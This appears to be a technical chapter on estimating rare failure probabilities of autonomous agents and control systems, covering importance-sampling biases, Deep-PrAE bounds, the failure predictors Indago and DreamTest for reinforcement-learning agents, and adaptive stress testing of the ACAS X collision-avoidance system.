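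Arief and colleagues consider a system that fails when a Gaussian variable X, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, is above γ or below −kγ, where k is less than 3. The tester knows only about the upper failures and centres the proposal on γ. The weight of a draw x is then e^(γ²/2 − γx), which is very small for the upper failures and very large for the lower ones. As γ grows and failures become rarer, the true variance relative to p² grows exponentially. With a moderate number of runs, however, the estimate almost always settles near the probability of the upper failures alone. A longer treatment, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021), reports that the relative variance the tester would calculate from the results grows only in proportion to γ. It also notes that all of this happens even though the estimator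 is unbiased.

The same thing happened with the cross-entropy method, a standard method, in a two-dimensional test where the failures had two dominating points and a probability as low as 4 × 10⁻²⁴. When restricted to a single bell curve, the method found only one of the two points. Its estimates were about 50% too low, even though their apparent relative error was mostly under 5%. It did well with a mixture of two bell curves, but a tester would have to know that two were needed. Adaptive multilevel splitting, which estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones by passing through a series of thresholds, gave estimates that were 30–40% too low.

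### An upper bound instead of an estimate

Arief and colleagues' remedy, which they call Deep-PrAE, gives up on estimating p directly and calculates an upper bound. It relies on an assumption called orthogonal monotonicity: if the system fails from some condition, it also fails from any condition that is at least as extreme in every coordinate. If a car crashes when the vehicle ahead brakes at a certain rate, for example, it also crashes when that vehicle brakes harder. One safe run then proves that every milder condition is safe too. The method has five steps:

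1. Collect a set of safe and failed runs, using any sampling method that finds enough failures.
2. Draw a box from the origin to each safe condition. By the assumption, everything in these boxes is safe.
3. Train a neural network to separate safe conditions from failures, then adjust its threshold until every condition it classes as safe lies inside the boxes. The network now classes every true failure as a failure, along with some safe conditions.
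4. Find the dominating points of this enlarged failure set one by one, starting with the most likely. An optimiser can do this exactly, because the type of network used has a boundary made of flat pieces.
5. Sample from a mixture of bell curves centred on those points, and estimate the probability of the enlarged set.

The enlarged set contains every true failure, so its probability is at least p. A poor network loosens the bound but doesn't make it too low. The last step needs no further runs of the system, since the network classifies each draw as a failure or not. Similarly, a set that contains only failures gives a lower bound.

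In the two-dimensional test, the bounds contained the true value at every setting, even though the training runs came from the single-curve version of cross-entropy that had missed half the failures. Arief and colleagues also simulated a car following another car, with the lead driver changing acceleration at random 15 times in a minute. In one setting, the boxes without a network gave 5,644 dominating points, and the network reduced this to 42. They report that checking whether the crash rate was below 10⁻⁸ would take 1,000 runs and about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for plain Monte Carlo.

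These savings depend on knowing which direction is more dangerous. Arief and colleagues describe even the car-following case as only close to monotone, and a humanoid's starting pose or a track defined by 12 numbers has no obvious scale from mild to extreme. The method also works only if a single safe run proves that a condition is safe. In the two-region example, 95% of runs from B end safely, so a box drawn from one of them could wrongly rule out the whole region.

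### When a missed region does little harm

Finding every dominating point can be impractical. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) estimates how often random noise would make a small neural network misread a handwritten digit. The search took a week to find the first 100 dominating points and was far from finished. Yet a proposal centred on the first point alone gave almost the same estimates as one using 40 points, and both agreed with plain Monte Carlo where plain Monte Carlo was feasible.

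Bai and colleagues conclude that variance is too strict a standard. A proposal that ignores a minor region may have a very large variance, but only because of an event that will almost certainly not happen during the test. They propose asking instead whether the estimate is likely to be close to p after a moderate number of runs. They prove that it is if the missed region contributes a negligible share of p and the test is unlikely to sample from it. Under common assumptions about P, both conditions hold as failures become rarer, because the most likely failures come to outnumber all the others.

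The position of the missed region matters as well as its size. In another experiment, Bai and colleagues estimated the chance that the running total of ten random steps ever reaches a threshold. There are ten dominating points, one for each step at which the total might cross. A proposal centred on only one of them gave an estimate of 9.15 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 9.51 × 10⁻⁸ from a much longer calculation. Failures outside that point's region made up 14.5% of p, but they were close enough that about 39 of the 10,000 draws landed among them. The book chapter *An Introduction to Rare Event Simulation and Importance Sampling* likewise says that approximate knowledge of the most likely failures may be enough, because random draws also cover the area around them.

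Bai and colleagues then counted a crossing in either direction as a failure. Fewer than one in a million draws from the same proposal landed on the opposite side, so the estimate left out half of p. The estimate was 9.4 × 10⁻⁸, with a 95% interval of about ±7%, while the true value was 1.9 × 10⁻⁷.

They also work through an example in which their own method goes wrong. A system fails when a standard Gaussian variable is above 4 or below −4.04, and the lower failures are 84% as likely as the upper ones. A proposal centred on 4 produces a lower failure about once in 2 × 10¹⁵ draws, so a test of 1,000 draws almost certainly gives an estimate 46% too low. Taking more draws is not a practical remedy. If a lower failure did appear among 1,000 draws, its weight would be at least 3 × 10¹⁰, and the estimated failure probability would exceed 30 million.

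Bai and colleagues consider a 46% error arguably acceptable because the estimate still has the right order of magnitude. By the factor-of-3 standard used for DeepMind's agents, the usual estimate in the two-region example would also count as a success. But this is reassuring only if the missed region is minor, which the test can't establish. If the agent failed from B 45% of the time instead of 5%, p would be 5 × 10⁻⁴, but the same 1,000-run test would still give 5 × 10⁻⁵, ten times too low, in 74% of cases.

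Even an error of a factor of two can mislead engineers about whether a repair has worked. If they retrain the agent until it no longer fails from A, its true failure probability falls by half, to 5 × 10⁻⁵, but the next test with the same predictor will probably find no failures. Bai and colleagues offer their standard as a complement to the stricter one, for problems where finding every dominating point is infeasible, and they call for better ways to detect underestimates.

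### Errors that more runs do not remove

In the two-region example, the error comes from variance, so a long enough test would correct it. After 100,000 runs, the chance of seeing no failure from B is under 4%. Other errors are biases, which means the average estimate over many tests is wrong. Running more episodes reduces the variance but leaves the bias.

The simplest bias comes from breaking the support condition. If the predictor scored B at exactly zero, the estimate would settle at 5 × 10⁻⁵ however long the test ran. A score can end up at zero if a tester discards every condition below some score, or if a computer rounds a very small score down. In a 1,000-run test, a score of zero and a score of 10⁻⁶ would usually give the same result.

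Self-normalised weights introduce another bias. When P is known only up to a constant factor, testers divide the weighted failures by the sum of the weights instead of by n. The online text *Monte Carlo Integration and Variance Reduction* says that this bias is proportional to 1/n, so it shrinks faster than the standard error, and that the method is often more stable in practice. Self-normalising changes the estimate by only a few per cent in the two-region example, but it can fail badly when almost all the draws come from one region. If the tester took 99.9% of the draws from A, then in 37% of 1,000-run tests every draw would come from A and have the same weight. The self-normalised estimate would then be about 5%, the failure rate within A, which is 500 times p. The ordinary estimate from the same runs would be about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

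A tester can also introduce bias by choosing between two estimates after seeing them. Suppose the tester runs plain Monte Carlo in parallel, as Uesato and colleagues suggest, and reports the guided estimate unless a single failure dominates it, then switches to the plain estimate. In the two-region example, this rule discards the guided estimate in exactly those tests that found B. The average reported value drops from 10⁻⁴ to about 5.2 × 10⁻⁵, so a rule meant to guard against high variance introduces bias. Always reporting the larger of the two estimates gives an average of about 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ when each method gets 1,000 runs. A weighted average of the two remains unbiased if the weights are fixed in advance.

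Picking the checkpoint with the lowest estimated failure rate has a similar effect. If 50 checkpoints all fail equally often and each estimate is based on about 17 failures, the lowest estimate will typically be about half the true rate, because it is partly low by chance. The tester can remove this bias by testing the chosen checkpoint again with new episodes. New episodes do not help if the same predictor guides them and has the same blind spot, because the selection then favours checkpoints whose failures lie in B. A related problem arises when developers use one learned model both to train an agent and to choose its tests.

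Finally, the operating distribution or the simulator may be wrong. If region B makes up 1% of conditions in actual use instead of 0.1%, the true failure probability is 5.5 × 10⁻⁴, and an estimate of 10⁻⁴ is more than five times too low even if it is exact for the assumed distribution. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, give an example of a wrong model. They took a set of starting conditions from which a car should always stop in time behind another, assuming that it can brake at 8 metres per second squared. When they simulated the same set with braking of only 3 metres per second squared, 0.845% of the starts ended in collisions that no number of tests at the first braking figure would have revealed.

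### What defensive mixing and finite-sample bounds provide

Because a defensive mixture with a share α of draws from P caps every weight at 1/α, the average of (wc)² is at most 1/α times the average of wc, or p/α. A half-and-half mixture can therefore never have more than about twice the variance of plain Monte Carlo, however bad the predictor is. (If the tester alters the disturbance at every step, the choice between P and Q must be made once per episode, since caps on separate steps multiply.)

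This guarantee is valuable when the predictor gives a near-zero score to a case where the agent can fail. If it had scored B at 10⁻¹⁰ and everything else as before, the tester would visit B about once in 150,000 runs, and the variance would be 75 times that of plain Monte Carlo. A half-and-half mixture would reduce the variance to at most twice that of plain Monte Carlo.

Mixing in draws from P helps much less in the original example, where no weight is above 1.5. A half-and-half mix raises B's share of the tests from 0.067% to 0.083%, and the chance of seeing no failure from B in 1,000 runs falls only from 97% to 96%. A proposal that treats B like any ordinary condition can't sample it much more often than plain Monte Carlo does. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure from B, the tester needs about 60,000 draws from P.

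*Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) adds a safeguard to the cross-entropy method by including a heavy-tailed distribution in the proposal. Under this distribution, probability falls off slowly with distance, so draws from it can reach failures far from the centre. Its share of the proposal shrinks over successive rounds. The method starts with about 20 components and removes the redundant ones, so the tester does not have to guess the number of failure regions. In the paper's tests, it converged faster and gave more accurate estimates than the earlier version. However, a component can still move only towards failures that have appeared in the draws.

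Another approach is to replace the usual confidence interval with a bound that remains valid for any number of runs. Dietrich and colleagues combine a defensive mixture with such a bound. With probability at least 1 − β,

p ≤ p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1)),

where V is the observed variance of the weighted results and W is the largest weight that the proposal allows. (Their theorem as printed has the last term under the square root, but their proof gives this version.) The last term protects against missed failures, because it depends on the largest weight that could occur and not on the largest one seen. In the two-region example, a 1,000-run test that misses B gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.013. The bound is correct, unlike the ordinary confidence interval, but it is 130 times p. A plain test of 1,000 runs without a failure would give a bound of 0.003.

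Dietrich and colleagues tested their method on a simulated four-rotor drone that had to rise above 0.92 metres within a second, stay above that height and never exceed 1.5 metres. They trained a classifier to identify the region of starting conditions that led to failure, then drew 15% of their tests from that region and 85% from P. The region left out some of the failures. After a million runs, with β set to one in a million, their bound on the failure probability was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from plain sampling. A separate test of 100 million runs put the probability at about 0.0137. For the braking car, the gap between their bound and the true value shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for plain sampling.

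However, these failures were not rare, since a million plain runs of the quadrotor would produce about 13,700 of them. When p is very small, the last term of the bound dominates. W can't be less than 1 because the weights average 1, so at 95% confidence the bound can't fall below about 8.6/n, even with a perfect predictor. Showing that p is below 10⁻⁵ this way takes at least 860,000 runs, whereas 300,000 runs of plain Monte Carlo are enough if none of them fails.

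## Failure predictors built from training logs

The continuation approach assumes that an agent's failures during training show where the finished agent will fail. Uesato and colleagues had only indirect evidence for this assumption. Software engineers have since tested it more directly on three simulated tasks, using agents that fail much more often than DeepMind's did.

In the parking task, the agent has to drive a car into an assigned space, one of 20, without hitting the parked cars. The initial condition is 24 numbers that give the target space, the car's position and heading, and which spaces are occupied. In the humanoid task, a walking figure has to stay upright for 300 time steps, starting from 47 joint positions and velocities that each differ slightly from a standard pose. In the third task, set in the DonkeyCar simulator, the agent steers by camera along a track defined by 12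 commands and fails if it leaves the road.

### Indago

In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) trained agents on these tasks and built a tool called Indago to test them. Indago's failure predictor is a small neural network that takes an initial condition and gives a failure score between 0 and 1. It is trained on the initial conditions and outcomes in the agent's training log.

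Unlike DeepMind's predictor, this one has no input for training progress, so it treats the whole log as if it came from a single agent. The earliest episodes would mislead it, because a new agent acts almost at random and fails from nearly anywhere. Biagiola and Tonella tried discarding between 5% and 80% of the log and chose the predictor with the highest precision, which is the share of predicted failures that were real. Precision was 24% for parking, 25% for driving and 62% for the humanoid. Recall, the share of real failures that the predictor caught, was only 17%, 12% and 48%, respectively. Low recall is less of a problem for a search than for an estimate, because a search needs to find only some of the failures.

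Instead of picking the highest scorer among many random conditions, as DeepMind's search did, Indago alters a condition step by step to raise its score. The version that Biagiola and Tonella recommend uses hill climbing:

1. Start from an initial condition that caused a failure during training.
2. Calculate the gradient of the predictor's score, which shows how much the score would change if each number in the condition changed slightly.
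3. Make altered copies by changing the number with the largest gradient, in the direction that raises the score. Discard any copy that breaks the rules of the task.
4. Keep the copy with the highest score and repeat from step 2 until time runs out, after 5 seconds for parking and the humanoid or 30 seconds for driving.
5. Run the agent from the resulting condition.

Indago can also use a genetic algorithm, which works on a population of conditions. It swaps parts between pairs of high-scoring conditions, alters the results, and replaces the lowest-scoring conditions with more old failures.

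Each method produced 100 initial conditions. Outcomes in the humanoid and driving simulators vary by chance, so Biagiola and Tonella ran those agents ten times from each condition and counted the condition as a failure if more than half the runs failed. The table gives the average number of failures over ten repetitions. The three searches that alter conditions all used gradients.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
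|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepMind's sampling search | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Hill climbing from random conditions | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Hill climbing from old failures | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Genetic algorithm from old failures | 27 | 4 | 42 |
| Replay of old failures | 31 | 1 | 13 |

Biagiola and Tonella report that hill climbing from old failures found 50% more failures than DeepMind's search, though the rounded figures in the table give 42%. By their measures, the failures were 78% more diverse in their initial conditions and 74% more diverse in the agent's behavior.

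Much of this advantage came from the starting points. Hill climbing from random conditions found 12 failures across the three tasks, while DeepMind's search found 19. Replaying old failures found 45, compared with 27 for hill climbing from those same failures. In the parking task, 31 of 100 old failures still made the agent fail, but only 13 in 100 did after hill climbing had altered such conditions to raise their scores. The alterations apparently produced many conditions that the predictor scored too high.

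Old failures are not always good starting points. To study such cases, Biagiola and Tonella trained new agents under easier conditions, with no parked cars, smaller variations in the starting pose and gentler bends. Replaying these agents' old failures produced one failure in 100 for parking, one for the humanoid and two for driving, hardly better than random testing. Hill climbing from random conditions, using the predictor trained on the same logs, did better, finding three failures in 100 for each agent.

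A predictor trained on a graded score did better still, finding 3, 12 and 10. The score measured how close the humanoid came to falling and, for driving, how far the car strayed from the centre of the road. After Biagiola and Tonella discarded the first 30% of each log, only 17 failures remained for parking and 13 for driving, too few to train a good classifier. A predictor trained on a graded score can also learn from near misses, which are more common. The graded score worked less well for parking, where it was the length of the episode, because a long episode may mean only that the car started far from its space.

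In the main experiment, the agents learned to handle every failing condition after further training, so the failures came from weaknesses in the agents, not from impossible tasks.

### Rerunning old failures with the finished agent

A training log records how earlier versions of the agent performed. If the agent has improved since, it may now succeed where the log records a failure. This problem is called label staleness. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured it in *DREAMTEST* for the same three tasks by running the finished agents once from each of thousands of logged initial conditions.

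| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions rerun | 4,547 | 10,658 | 5,162 |
| Old failures that now passed | 71 | 439 | 227 |
| Old passes that now failed | 20 | 406 | 291 |
| Failure rate in the log | 2.6% | 7.0% | 11.5% |
| Failure rate when rerun | 1.4% | 6.6% | 12.8% |
| Share of old failures that now passed | 60% | 59% | 38% |
| Share of old passes that now failed | 0.5% | 4% | 6% |

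The last two rows are approximate because they assume that the rerun conditions had the same failure rate as the whole log. By this calculation, more than half of the old failures no longer occurred for parking and the humanoid, and more than a third no longer occurred for DonkeyCar. Even so, a parking layout that had caused a failure in training was about 90 times as likely to cause one now as a layout that had not. For the other two agents, the ratio was about ten.

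Chance may explain part of the staleness, since the same agent can fail from a condition on one run and pass on the next. If chance were the only cause, labels would change from pass to fail about as often as from fail to pass. The humanoid's counts, 439 and 406, fit this pattern. They differ by 33, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 29 (the square root of the 845 changed labels). The counts would also be similar if the agent had lost some weaknesses and gained others. Running the finished agent twice from each condition would help tell these explanations apart, but Xu and colleagues ran it once, and they acknowledge that single-run labels are noisy.

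The parking agent had clearly improved. It had 51 more new passes than new failures, more than five times the difference that chance would typically produce. The DonkeyCar agent seems to have become slightly worse than the average of its earlier versions, with 64 more new failures than new passes, nearly three times the difference typical of chance.

These agents are an easy test of the continuation approach because the earlier versions in the logs were almost as good as the finished ones. Parking failures fell by about half, and humanoid failures barely fell. DeepMind's driving agents had improved far more, and the finished versions passed on every track that replay drew from their old failures. Old failures are therefore likely to lose their predictive value faster when an agent improves more, and the three benchmarks can't show whether failures at a rate of one in ten predict those at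 one in 100,000.

#### How well the predictor ranks conditions

Xu and colleagues also checked whether stale labels make a predictor less accurate. They trained Indago's classifier on part of each log, used it to rank the remaining conditions, and compared the ranking with both the old and the fresh outcomes. One of their measures was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen passing one. It is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

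The classifier ranked conditions about as well on fresh labels as on old ones. Its AUROC went from 0.65 to 0.68 for parking, stayed at 0.71 for the humanoid, and went from 0.70 to 0.69 for DonkeyCar. This is compatible with most old failures not recurring, because the classifier learns which kinds of condition are dangerous rather than what happened in each episode. If the agent fails 40% of the time from a group of poses, most of the poses that caused a fall in one run won't cause one in the next, but the group remains just as dangerous. Uesato and colleagues' simplified case, in which each condition has a fixed difficulty and the agent's overall fallibility changes, predicts this result.

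However, an AUROC of 0.7 means the classifier puts three in ten pairs in the wrong order, so it was a mediocre predictor on both sets of labels. AUROC is also insensitive to new kinds of failure. Suppose a tenth of the finished agent's failures were of a kind absent from the log, and the classifier scored them no better than chance. Its AUROC would fall only from 0.70 to 0.68, which is within the variation Xu and colleagues saw when they split the data differently.

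### Predicting how an episode unfolds

Indago uses only the start and the outcome of each logged episode. Xu and colleagues' own predictor, DreamTest, also uses the observations, actions and rewards in between. It is a world model, a neural network that learns how a situation changes from one step to the next. Given a new initial condition, DreamTest generates an imagined rollout, which is a simulated episode produced entirely inside the network:

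1. Convert the initial condition into a starting state, part of which is random.
2. Predict the agent's next action from the current state.
3. Predict the next state from the current state, the action and the initial condition.
4. Predict the probability dₜ that the episode ends at this step, and a failure score yₜ in case it does.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the episode has almost certainly ended or reaches a time limit.

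The score for one rollout is

s = Σ Sₜ₋₁ dₜ yₜ,

where Sₜ₋₁ is the probability that the episode has lasted beyond step t − 1. Suppose an imagined parking attempt has a 30% chance of ending at step 20, where the failure score is 0.8, and otherwise ends at step 40, where the score is 0.1. Its score is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. DreamTest averages this over several rollouts of the same condition, which differ because of the random part of the state.

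Scoring a condition this way requires neither the simulator nor the agent. DreamTest imitates the agent's actions from the training log, so it partly imitates earlier versions of the agent. Xu and colleagues suggest using the real policy in future work.

The next table compares DreamTest with Indago's classifier on the finished agents. The first three rows use new labels for logged conditions. For the other five, Xu and colleagues chose separate sets of conditions unlike most of the training data. The second measure, AUPRC, summarises precision at every level of recall. A random ranking has an AUPRC equal to the failure rate in the test set, so AUPRC figures are comparable only within a row.

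| Test conditions | AUROC, classifier | AUROC, DreamTest | AUPRC, classifier | AUPRC, DreamTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking, logged | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.061 | 0.120 |
| Humanoid, logged | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.149 | 0.198 |
| DonkeyCar, logged | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.235 | 0.422 |
| Parking, target spaces not used in training | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.039 | 0.067 |
| Parking, starting positions beyond the training range | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.066 | 0.203 |
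| Humanoid, 20% most unusual torso heights | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.221 | 0.298 |
| Humanoid, 5% most unusual torso heights | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.230 | 0.327 |
| DonkeyCar, 20% most sharply curved tracks | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.299 | 0.475 |

DreamTest ranked conditions better than the classifier in every row. Stale labels hardly affected it either. From old to fresh labels, its AUROC fell by at most 0.015. Its AUPRC went from 0.156 to 0.120 for parking, from 0.210 to 0.198 for the humanoid and from 0.393 to 0.422 for DonkeyCar. AUPRC moved in the same direction as the failure rate in all three cases.

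Both predictors did worst on target spaces the agent had not trained on. The classifier's AUROC there was 0.43, which is worse than random, so a tester who followed its scores would tend to avoid the dangerous layouts. DreamTest scored 0.63, no better than one of the simpler predictors that Xu and colleagues also tried. The humanoid and DonkeyCar sets are less demanding tests of unfamiliar conditions because they contain the extreme cases in a random pool rather than conditions outside the usual range.

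To test whether imagining episodes improved predictions, Xu and colleagues kept the trained network but predicted failure directly from its internal representation of the initial condition. On old labels, AUPRC fell from 0.393 to 0.177 for DonkeyCar and from 0.156 to 0.121 for parking, but only from 0.210 to 0.205 for the humanoid. They suggest that the starting pose largely determines whether the humanoid falls, whereas a driving failure depends on a long series of interactions with the road. DreamTest's extra accuracy requires more computation, with each model taking between 20 minutes and an hour to train, compared with under ten minutes for the classifier.

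### Failures found in 50 tests

Better rankings led to more failures per test. The simplest search that Xu and colleagues tried, which they call ranking, uses the predictor to score 3,000 random conditions and runs the agent once from each of the 50 with the highest scores. They counted only novel failures, those from initial conditions that the training log did not already record as failing. Each predictor in this table averages ten separately trained models.

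| Method | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 0.5 | 4 at most | under 1 |
| Replay of old failures | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ranking with Indago's classifier | 2.7 | 14.3 | 6.4 |
| Ranking with DreamTest | 6.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Hill climbing with DreamTest | 14.5 | 19.9 | 4.7 |

Replay scores zero by definition, because it only runs conditions already logged as failures. Judging by the relabelling results, replaying 50 of these failures would have made the finished agents fail about 20 times in parking, 20 for the humanoid and 31 on DonkeyCar. That is more than any method in the table for parking and DonkeyCar, and about as many as the best one for the humanoid. A tester who only wants examples of failure from agents like these could therefore replay the log, and would need a predictor only to find new ones.

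The improvement over random testing is small compared with the 3,100-fold reduction for DeepMind's humanoid, partly because these agents fail often. If random testing finds three or four failures in 50 tests, even a perfect predictor can find only about 15 times as many.

Random testing found fewer than one DonkeyCar failure in 50 tests, which is surprisingly low. The finished agent failed in 12.8% of the logged conditions, and at that rate 50 tests would produce about six failures. The random tests probably used easier tracks than the log did. If so, the agent's failure probability is about 13% under the log's operating distribution and below 2% under that of the random tests.

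Excluding repeated failures also changes the comparison between Indago and DeepMind's search. A search that starts from old failures can propose the same conditions again, whereas DeepMind's search draws new conditions each time. On DonkeyCar, the genetic algorithm guided by DreamTest produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 tests, of which 33 were exact repeats from the log. Biagiola and Tonella counted every failure, so their genetic algorithm's 42 driving failures may include many repeats.

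Xu and colleagues' results for a single copy of Indago's classifier give a fairer comparison. Over the three tasks, ranking, which closely resembles DeepMind's search, found 17.8 novel failures in 150 tests, while hill climbing found 21.3 (20% more) and the genetic algorithm found 15.2. Hill climbing's advantage was therefore smaller in this comparison, and the genetic algorithm had none.

### Different kinds of failure

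A condition that differs from an old failure only in the fourth decimal place counts as novel, but it probably exposes the same weakness. The studies therefore also measure diversity by recording what the agent did in each failed run, such as the car's path or the height of the humanoid's torso, and clustering similar runs. A method whose failures fall into more clusters has found more kinds of failure.

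Searches that found more failures often found less variety among them. In Biagiola and Tonella's driving experiment, the genetic algorithm found almost four times as many failures as hill climbing, but nearly all of them belonged to the same cluster of behaviour. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) presents Indago-Nexus, a later version of Indago that looks for conditions that have a high failure score and differ from those it has already chosen. For parking, it found a median of seven kinds of failure compared with Indago's five, but fewer failures in total (10 compared with 14.5). For driving, it found 5.5 kinds compared with three, and for the humanoid both tools found one. Bartlett and colleagues compared it only with Indago's genetic algorithm, not with hill climbing, which Biagiola and Tonella had recommended for its greater diversity.

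The number of kinds of failure depends on how finely the algorithm divides the failures, so Xu and colleagues repeated their analysis with every number of clusters from 2 to 40. Under ranking, DreamTest reached the most clusters at almost every setting for parking and the humanoid, but on DonkeyCar it led only when the clusters were small.

None of these measures establishes the coverage that risk estimation requires. In Biagiola and Tonella's experiments, hill climbing from old failures reached every cluster of initial conditions for parking and driving, but they built the clusters from failures found by at least one of the compared methods. A kind of failure that every method missed would have no cluster, so missing it would not lower the score below 100%.

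### What estimation would require

All three studies search for failures, and none calculates a weighted failure rate. Most of their search methods could not produce one. The probability that hill climbing or the genetic algorithm produces a given condition is hard to calculate, so the tester has no importance weights. Ranking never runs the agent from conditions below its cut-off, which violates the support condition.

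A tester could instead put either predictor into DeepMind's estimator, which needs only a score for each condition. The relative size of the scores would then matter as well as their order. DreamTest's scores are not true probabilities, because Xu and colleagues trained it on a larger share of failures than the log contained. On DonkeyCar, the imagined car also sometimes keeps driving past the point where the real one crashed, which pushes the scores towards zero.

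The three studies therefore test the predictor but not the estimator, and their agents fail often enough that plain Monte Carlo would suffice. On the logged conditions, the finished agents failed in 1.4% to 12.8% of episodes. For a relative standard error of 10%, plain Monte Carlo needs only about 7,000 episodes at the lowest rate and 700 at the highest. Xu and colleagues' 4,547 parking reruns already gave that agent's failure rate on logged layouts with a relative standard error of about 12%.

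## Adaptive stress testing of aircraft and car systems

The failure predictors described so far mostly score the start of an episode, but many failures depend on what happens afterwards. For example, whether two aircraft nearly collide depends on how both pilots climb, descend and turn over the next minute. Adaptive stress testing searches for such failures by training a second agent, the adversary, to choose disturbances at every time step to make the system under test fail. The system under test does not have to use machine learning.

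Almost any system fails if the disturbances are extreme enough. A car can't avoid a crash if an oncoming driver swerves into its lane at the last moment, and engineers learn little from such a crash. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) therefore reward the adversary for causing a failure with disturbances that are as likely as possible. They developed the method for aircraft. Others have since applied it to self-driving cars, electric ferries and planning programs based on language models, according to *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026).

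### The objective and the reward

Let sₜ be the state of the simulation at step t and aₜ the disturbance that the adversary chooses. P(aₜ | sₜ) is the likelihood of that disturbance under the operating distribution. If disturbances at different steps are independent, the likelihood of a whole path is the product of these terms, and the adversary's problem is to

maximise Π P(aₜ | sₜ), subject to the last state being a failure.

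Reinforcement-learning algorithms maximise a sum of rewards, so Lee and colleagues convert the problem into a reward with three cases:

- a fixed bonus R, if the run ends in a failure
- −d, if the run ends without one, where d is the miss distance, such as how close two aircraft came to each other
- log P(aₜ | sₜ), at every step before the end.

The log-probabilities of the steps sum to the log-probability of the whole path, so the most likely failing path earns the highest total reward. The miss distance gives the adversary a graded score, which helps it improve before it has caused any failure.

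The reward matches the objective only if the bonus and the miss penalty are large enough. Suppose a drone flies for 50 steps, with a 10% chance of a gust at each. It misses its landing pad if gusts hit in all of the last five steps, or in at least 12 steps overall. The most likely failing path has 45 calm steps followed by five gusts. Its probability is 0.9⁴⁵ × 0.1⁵ = 8.7 × 10⁻⁸, and the natural logarithm of that is −16.3. For a completely calm flight, the log-probability is −5.3. The difference is about 11, so if R and d add up to less than that, the adversary earns more reward by choosing no gusts.

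Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, found this trade-off when testing a commercial self-driving truck system. Their adversary added errors to the truck's estimate of a nearby vehicle's position. With a fixed penalty of 500 for ending without a collision, 45% of training episodes ended in a collision. A penalty of 10,000 raised this to 96%, but the average log-likelihood of the errors fell from −2,465 to −5,360. The collision rate did not rise steadily with the penalty, since penalties of 1,000 and 5,000 gave 72% and 55%.

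### Searching through random seeds

Lee and colleagues tested collision avoidance software that came as a compiled program whose internal state was hidden. They therefore needed a search that could run without access to the state or direct control of the disturbances.

Adaptive stress testing controls the simulator through its random number generator. A generator started from the same number, called a seed, always produces the same sequence. At each step the adversary chooses a seed, and the simulator uses it to draw the disturbance from P. The simulator then returns the likelihood of that disturbance, whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance. To go back to an earlier point in a run, the search resets the simulator and replays the seeds up to that point. The list of seeds so far can therefore represent the hidden state.

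To choose the seeds, Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, a method that builds a tree of possible choices and explores the promising branches more often. Each run works as follows:

1. Reset the simulator and start at the root of the tree.
2. At a point that the search has visited N times, try a new random seed if it has tried fewer than 0.5 × N^0.85 seeds there.
3. Otherwise, reuse the seed with the highest value of Q + 100√(log N / m), where Q is the average total reward after choosing that seed and m is the number of times the search has chosen it. The second term favours seeds that it has rarely tried.
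4. On reaching a sequence of seeds that is not yet in the tree, add it and finish the run with random seeds.
5. Update the averages along the path, and keep a record of the best path so far.

Neighboring seeds, such as 41 and 42, produce unrelated disturbances, so the search can't make a turn slightly sharper, for example. It can only try more seeds and keep the good ones. With the 2,000 runs used for each two-aircraft encounter, the rule in step 2 allows about 320 different seeds at the first time step, or roughly six runs per seed. The tree is therefore wide and shallow, and randomly chosen seeds probably determine most of each encounter.

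### Near mid-air collisions

Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry a system that warns pilots of nearby traffic and tells them to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. The established version is TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of its successor, ACAS X, for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They counted a failure, called a near mid-air collision, whenever two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

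The starting positions and speeds came from a statistical model of US radar data and stayed fixed during each search. The adversary controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow. The pilots always obeyed instructions, with a delay of five seconds for the first and three seconds for later ones. The sensors had no noise.

The search found a near collision from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft, and from 25 of 100 with three. In one typical case, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay, so the pilot told to climb started from below the other aircraft. Several cases required behaviour that pilots rarely show, such as manoeuvring hard against an instruction before obeying it.

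The most useful three-aircraft case involved the messages that pairs of aircraft exchange so that they don't both climb. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages normally stays level while the others go around it, but the search found encounters in which all three aircraft received conflicting messages. All three then got the same instruction and approached each other without gaining any vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem, and both they and the TCAS developers were working on it.

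Lee and colleagues also ran tree search and plain Monte Carlo for equal computing time on a laptop, again with 100 starting positions. Tree search found more near collisions as the time increased, while plain Monte Carlo found none.

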